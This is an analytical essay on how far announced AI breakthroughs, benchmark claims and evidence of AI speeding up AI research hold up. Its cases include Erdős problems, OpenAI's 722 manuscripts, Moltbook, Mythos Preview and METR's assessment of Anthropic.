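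The difference between 5 and 6.8 arises only if a tester counts spans rather than metres. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users face them would get the average right. More usefully, Gans points out that users who learn where the long spans are can avoid them. An experienced programmer gives the agent jobs that suit it and does the rest by hand, while a newcomer with the same subscription hands over everything and gets worse results. Both can report their success rates honestly and still disagree. Learning where a model is reliable is slow when tasks vary a lot, and a new model can make some of that knowledge obsolete.

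### What personal experience can establish

One success, if the user has checked it properly, proves that a model can do a task. If an agent restructures a program and the program still passes its tests and works for its users, the agent did the task, even if it has a low benchmark score. A failure proves only that this model failed on this attempt.

Personal experience is weak evidence of reliability. Ten successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This bound applies only if the user picked the ten tasks at random from the work in question, and most people pick tasks they expect to go well.

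Time saved is even harder to judge, because users almost never compare how long similar work takes with and without AI. A user could do this by copying METR's original design, which means listing tasks in advance, tossing a coin to decide which ones to do without AI, and timing all of them, including any checking and repairs. It would take many tasks, since METR's own 246 could only narrow the slowdown to between 2% and 39%.

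## How well do announced breakthroughs survive checking?

Most people hear about a new model's abilities from the company that built it, long before they can test them. The company chooses which of its results to publish. Staff, customers and commentators then pass on the most striking ones, often in stronger words. Checks usually reach fewer people and come later, because outsiders first need access to the model, the data or the proof.

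### Choosing which scores to show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that 11 leading AI developers named in their 2025 release announcements. The 139 releases featured 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

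Selective reporting can mislead even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run the same 20 benchmarks, and each benchmark is a coin toss between the two. The chance that both models win at least five is about 99%, so both companies can almost always publish a table of five benchmarks on which their model beat the other.

The study can't show how often companies do this, because it covers only what they published. Some of the variety is harmless, since a model that makes videos needs different tests from one that writes code. But a customer comparing two models often finds few tests with scores for both.

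Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a test of coding. Others labelled it "reasoning", and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had created or helped to create.

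Criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its use. Humanity's Last Exam is a popular test of expert knowledge. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in release announcements that year came after the report.

Meta went further than selection with its Llama 4 models in 2025. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A customer who downloaded one of those models could not expect it to match all of the advertised scores.

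Branford and Kraft overstate the case when they conclude that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out of the debate. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as at least partly tests of mathematics, and later models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Selective reporting probably exaggerates one model's lead over its rivals more than it exaggerates the models' overall progress.

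Studies of the press differ on how much journalists add to AI hype. Baack and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis finding that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI and that reporters often take their claims at face value. They also cite a 2026 study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that reporting didn't necessarily fuel hype. Coverage in those newspapers presented AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open to dispute.

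### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems before his death in 1996, many easy to state and some very hard to solve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 several OpenAI researchers posted about using GPT-5 on this list.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The first post sounded modest. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

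Bloom soon objected to Weil's post, calling it "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. On the website, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found previously published papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. In this case the correction spread widely, partly because rivals joined in. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing".

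GPT-5's work was still useful. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain that Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered across so many sources that it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is really open. GPT-5 also found previously published partial results on ten more problems.

Some critics also overstated their case. An executive's careless post about a literature search is poor evidence about whether AI can prove new theorems, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear.

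Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve one of Erdős's best-known problems. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), this time OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it, and published the result with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

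Amateurs also made the October mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced that AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. The pair's next result, on Problem 728, survived checking. A second AI tool confirmed the logic of the proof, and a forum member with a good record of finding forgotten solutions searched for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still notes that an older solution might exist, since no search can rule it out.

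Google DeepMind screened 700 of Bloom's open problems more systematically. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that it dealt with 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding old ones, while Quanta Magazine puts the split at four and nine. Either way, most of the 13 already had solutions. The AI's success rate at proving theorems is not 13 out of 700, because some of the 13 solutions came from literature searches and nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were really open.

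### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are meant only to watch. Within days, screenshots of agents debating their consciousness and founding a religion spread across social media. Andrej Karpathy compared the site to the start of a science-fiction takeoff.

The security company Wiz examined the site in its first week and found its database open to anyone. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent.

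Wiz's findings meant that nobody could tell which posts came from agents acting without instructions, though they didn't prove that people had written any particular post. The screenshots were therefore close to worthless as evidence of what agents do when left alone. Even a genuine post would have shown little, because a language model trained on internet forums and science fiction can be expected to write like both. It was still true, though less exciting, that large numbers of agents can run accounts and reply to one another.

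### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic's security claims for Claude Mythos Preview were much harder to check. In April 2026 the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair their products first. Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers, so outsiders could examine only a few worked examples and had to trust Anthropic about the rest.

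Some critics saw the restricted release as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. The security company AISLE had a more specific objection. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and reported that these models could also recognise several of the flaws.

Anthropic's defenders replied that AISLE had shown the models where to look. Recognising a faulty function is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and a model that flags every function as faulty would also pass AISLE's test. This is a convincing objection to any claim that cheaper models could have found the function unaided, but AISLE's result does suggest that they already had part of the ability.

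AISI tested the model that same month. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small simulated company network, which was only weakly defended. This was good evidence of a real advance in hacking, but it did not show whether the model could break into a well-protected company. AISI later reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two newer OpenAI models beat a hardened network in every completed run, though again with no active defenders.

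Anthropic later reported weaknesses in cryptography that it had found with Mythos Preview after spending $100,000 on tokens, as Willison (2026) noted at the start of August. The central claim in April, that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, has held up well. Outsiders can confirm the figure of "thousands" of flaws only gradually, as software makers fix them and publish the details.

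### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published results on roughly one in eleven.

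Companies don't always publish how many problems their models failed to solve. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August, each made for less than $2,000, Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A model that solves ten problems out of ten is much more reliable than one that solves ten out of a thousand, even if the ten proofs are identical.

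When OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts in October, it warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors to find.

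Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that people found in a day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a more thorough check of eleven of the papers, which claimed progress on central problems. Liu's group used its own tool, OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another decides which are real. It found a significant mistake in every paper, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision.

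About 45% of the manuscripts had a stronger guarantee because they came with code in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with the language.

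Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may not be the theorem in the paper. According to the Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so anyone who described all 290 as "verified by computer" would have been adding their own hype.

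A faulty definition can make a theorem meaningless even if the code appears to state it correctly. Suppose a theorem says that every "special" number has some property, but a coding error means that no number counts as special. Lean will accept the proof, because any statement about every member of an empty collection is true. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, even though Lean can check the proof.

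TechSpot reports that researchers also objected to OpenAI's use of a closed model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment to check claims about how the model found the theorems, such as the success rate or the cost. The objection matters less for the theorems themselves, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

Specialists in formal proof were nevertheless impressed. Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They worried that enthusiasts would now rush to put all of mathematics into code and do it badly.

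### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, as Liu describes, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, instead of as a conventional paper.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Further checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the proof, its extension to a wider family of functions, and a version of only 76,000 lines that had appeared on November 25.

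Certification was quick because nobody had to read 17 million lines. Lean's kernel checked the steps, and people only had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This was relatively easy because Lean's shared library had contained a formal statement of the hypothesis for years. A computer check contributes little to understanding why the proof works, which takes much longer.

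### Why some claims settle faster

These cases are prominent ones chosen for what they illustrate, so they can't show what share of AI announcements turn out to be false. Lists of AI's mathematical results can't provide an error rate either. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) treats its own list as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

| Claim | Who checked | Time to the first check | What stood |
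|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Bloom | Soon after the post | It found published solutions |
| AI solved Erdős Problem 333 | A forum user | Hours | Nothing new |
| Agents on Moltbook were acting on their own | Wiz | Less than a week | Agents can post and reply in large numbers |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws | AISLE, AISI | The same month; the total is still unconfirmed | A real advance in hacking |
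| OpenAI's model made progress on 372 problems | OpenAI, Lean users, Liu's group | One day for the first errors; checking continues | All but three manuscripts so far, some after repairs |
| Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis | Lean's community, Rubinstein | One day | All of it |

A computer check was the quickest way to settle a large claim completely. In July 2026, for example, Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. According to Liu, someone confirmed the counterexample in a different proof checker within a day. Proofs written in ordinary English take longer to check. In February, OpenAI tried the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".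 Experts eventually accepted about five of its solutions.

Bloom's correction shows that a claim can be settled quickly without a machine. Weil's claim concerned ten numbered problems, and anyone could look up the papers that solved them. Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws was just as definite, but the evidence had to stay secret. Claims about productivity take even longer to check because someone has to run a trial, and METR's second trial ran into trouble when developers refused to work without AI.

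A computer check may also cover only part of an announced result, which is easy to overlook when the check comes quickly. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted the proof that one exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem. The papers also say that there are infinitely many, but readers have to rely on the papers themselves for that claim.

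A proof checker cannot establish who deserves credit for a result or how important it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and mathematicians still argued over credit and over whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Liu also considers the version OpenAI solved, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, much less interesting than the version without one. The Jacobian counterexample is beyond dispute, but it applies only in three or more dimensions, and experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case.

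## Is AI speeding up its own development?

There is no quick way to check the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. A few companies hold most of the evidence, and the claim can mean several things. It may mean that AI writes much of the code at those companies, that their researchers make faster progress with AI's help, or that each better model helps to build the next one sooner.

### Good's intelligence explosion

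The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

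Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. It requires a machine that can improve its own design, and each improvement must speed up research by more than the work needed for the next one increases. Suppose every new model makes research 20% faster, but the next model takes 50% more work. Each model then takes 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as long to develop as the one before, and progress slows. If every new model instead makes research 60% faster, each takes about 0.94 times as long, and progress speeds up. We can't determine from Good's argument which case we are in.

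The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of how much it speeds up AI development. Anthropic has said that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges into its software. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week programming, and Claude takes over 80% of that work without using any of the researcher's time. The same week's work now takes 24 hours, so the researcher is 1.67 times as fast. If Claude wrote all the code, the work would still take 20 hours, because someone has to think of the experiments and interpret the results.

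### What eight times as much code is worth

The speedup in this example can't exceed a factor of two because the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But when code takes less effort to write, people also run experiments that weren't worth programming before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated what this increase implies for research, though others at METR disagree with the result.

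Kwa starts from a formula that economists often use for output that needs two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5, code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa also tried formulas in which other work can replace code more easily or less easily, and the estimates stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

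The choice of β has a much larger effect. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If researchers spend 30% of their time coding, the formula gives 1.87, and if they spend 70%, it gives 4.29.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is the middle of that range, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to around two. Some of the extra code may also have little value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Allowing for these problems, Kwa settled on a speedup of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

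In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, a median fourfold increase in their output. According to the LessWrong commenter wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) had reported a median twofold increase and a mean above threefold among heavy users. Wunan suspected that the numbers were inflated.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold speedup would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, a safety research group, thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research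 engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

Technical workers elsewhere reported smaller gains too. In METR's survey, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. All such self-reports are likely to overstate the gains, since the developers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

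### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic's overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power.

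In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with leading framing and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

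METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and months of public use had produced no reports of it doing so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's evidence was unpublished. An ordinary reader therefore could not have repeated even this limited check.

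In April, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was still well short of doubling its pace, and that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

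By this formula, if researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same chips, research moves only 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed of research, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

By August Anthropic was much closer to the threshold for automated research. Its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated version of that threshold, and the company's public position was that AI had sped up its work substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

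"Less than two" was therefore a true but poor description of the estimate, because a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that same week, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

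### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check of these claims so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its method. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but the team did not use those models itself.

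Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. News reports repeated the doubling more consistently than the qualifications. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned well-specified tasks only further down.

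The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The index alone can't rule out 1.1, which would mean that almost nothing had changed.

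Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Adding other companies' models can change the estimated difficulty of the tests, and therefore Anthropic's scores. METR says the gap may exist because the narrower analysis underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

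Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the same rate before and after it. The newer internal models don't fit that account, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's policy compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If the company had ever improved faster than its 2024–2025 trend, it would now be further from its threshold than it appears from METR's figure of 1.9.

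### How much of it is AI?

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described a more direct effect of AI. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more of them.

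Rates of progress have jumped before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A new training method can evidently almost double the pace by itself, so a doubled rate alone is weak evidence of automation. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the 80% figure.

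Many specialists had expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In the middle of the year, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up research less than its *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of that scenario. If METR is right, careful people have again underestimated AI and company staff were closer, although the staff also gave some much less believable numbers.

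In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster work may not speed up research by the same amount, because someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for it to run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

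### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that the 12-fold figure is close to what a doubling of progress would require. The argument starts by treating a model's ability as the product of two things, the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If g is the growth rate of each factor,

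g(ability) = g(algorithms) + g(computing)

Suppose both rates on the right are 1, so ability grows at a rate of 2. For ability to grow twice as fast, at a rate of 4, while computing stays at 1, algorithms have to improve at a rate of 3, three times as fast as before. If algorithms already contributed twice as much as computing, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

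To find better algorithms, researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. With the same chips, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce can't grow fast enough to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speedup might be about tenfold, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, though it could be substantially more or less.

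The first two steps are sensitive to METR's estimate. If algorithms and computing contributed equally before, and s is the overall speedup due to AI, then researchers must be (2s − 1)² times as fast. The table shows the result for several of METR's figures, with 80% of the extra progress attributed to AI in each case.

| Overall rate, compared with before | Part due to AI (s) | Researcher speedup needed |
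|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low, but would not surprise METR) | 1.24 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.32 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 1.72 | 6.0 |
| 3.0 (high, but would not surprise METR) | 2.60 | 17.6 |

These figures omit the allowance for harder ideas, which would raise them all. Even without it, they range from about two to nearly 18, so we can conclude little more from "tenfold" than that the speedup is large if METR's central estimate is right.

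The exact weight on labour matters less. With Greenblatt's 0.55 instead of Cotra's 0.5, tripling progress on algorithms requires a speedup of 7.4 instead of nine. Kwa gets a much lower figure, 3.5, by applying the formula to a doubling of research as a whole, without first separating algorithms from training compute, so part of the apparent disagreement is over what has doubled.

A more doubtful assumption is that faster labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, researchers eventually spend their time waiting for chips, and no amount of AI assistance could double progress by making them faster. AI can also save computing directly, for example when an agent notices a failing training run in its first hour. Cotra's formula would count the whole benefit as faster labour and overstate how much faster people work.

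The tenfold estimate's agreement with the emoji polls is weak evidence, because the estimate is a rough derivation and the poll answers are guesses by people who can't observe how fast they would have worked without AI. Kwa's estimate from code is better grounded and much lower, though it covers only coding agents in the second quarter. By his formula, Anthropic would need to produce 100 times as much code as before AI to get a tenfold speedup from code alone. Either AI had begun to help a great deal with the rest of research by October, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

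Cotra writes in the subtitle that the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR measured one faster period but did not show that the acceleration compounds, with each speedup bringing a larger one.

### Inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use agents, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

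Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled most of those problems. But most people still used agents sparingly, and when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases.

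eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* raises two objections to reading these numbers as a measure of progress. OpenAI reported 3.1 times more agent running time but did not show that this produced 3.1 times more science. The computing power available to researchers had also increased substantially, so they could have run more experiments even without better agents. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

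The November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), found that agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) specifies that researchers had delegated these tasks, so the figure is not a share of all research. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they may choose harder tasks as the agents improve.

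An AI agent that fails at more than half of its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. With a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, hardly better than doing the task by hand. With a 46% success rate, it is 2.12 hours, a speedup of 1.4. These figures would be much worse if the agent's failures were hard to spot.

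Success also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those involving complex code for running trained models. Some top researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that price, a company has to be sure the agents are worth more than the extra researchers or experiments it could have paid for.

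### Do benchmarks overstate research ability?

The futurist Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that popular charts of AI progress badly overstate what models can do in real research. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. One extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR time horizons, put the leading model at 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

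Roughly a factor of four of this gap comes from comparing the companies' figures with the best model from any developer. When Naam matches the models, the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations or *AI 2027* predict.

This criticism applies less to METR's own measurements than to the extrapolations. METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours at 50% success unreliable, and its longest measured horizon at 80% success was about three hours in May. Naam acknowledges that METR has also been moving towards messier tasks.

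Naam lists three replies from critics: the capabilities index is the wrong basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The third could matter a good deal. The imaginary model from METR's formula has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, perhaps because the instructions left something out, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it could do that only on tasks of up to 39 minutes.

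Impossible tasks could therefore cut the measured horizon by a factor of about five even if the model stayed the same. They would not easily explain a factor of 33, and an employer who wants reliable work has to deal with vague instructions anyway. Naam has a good case that benchmark horizons should not be read as the length of job one can give a model without checking its work.

The case against a speedup in research is weaker. OpenAI's agents are reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes, but they finish nearly half of the much longer tasks that researchers give them. People who supervise the agents closely can benefit from this work long before the agents are reliable. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI, and so can't directly refute METR's estimate for Anthropic.

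### Falling pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss for each word fragment is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

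METR analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models receive more computing power and data, would have implied a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the last.

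OpenAI's result is valuable evidence of an acceleration because it comes from another company and doesn't depend on which benchmarks go into an index. It also covers a stage of training before companies train their models on tasks with checkable answers. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of text. A sevenfold change in the rate also doesn't mean that models improve seven times as fast at useful work, because the same drop in loss doesn't always produce the same gain in ability. The curve also doesn't show whether AI or people found the improvements.

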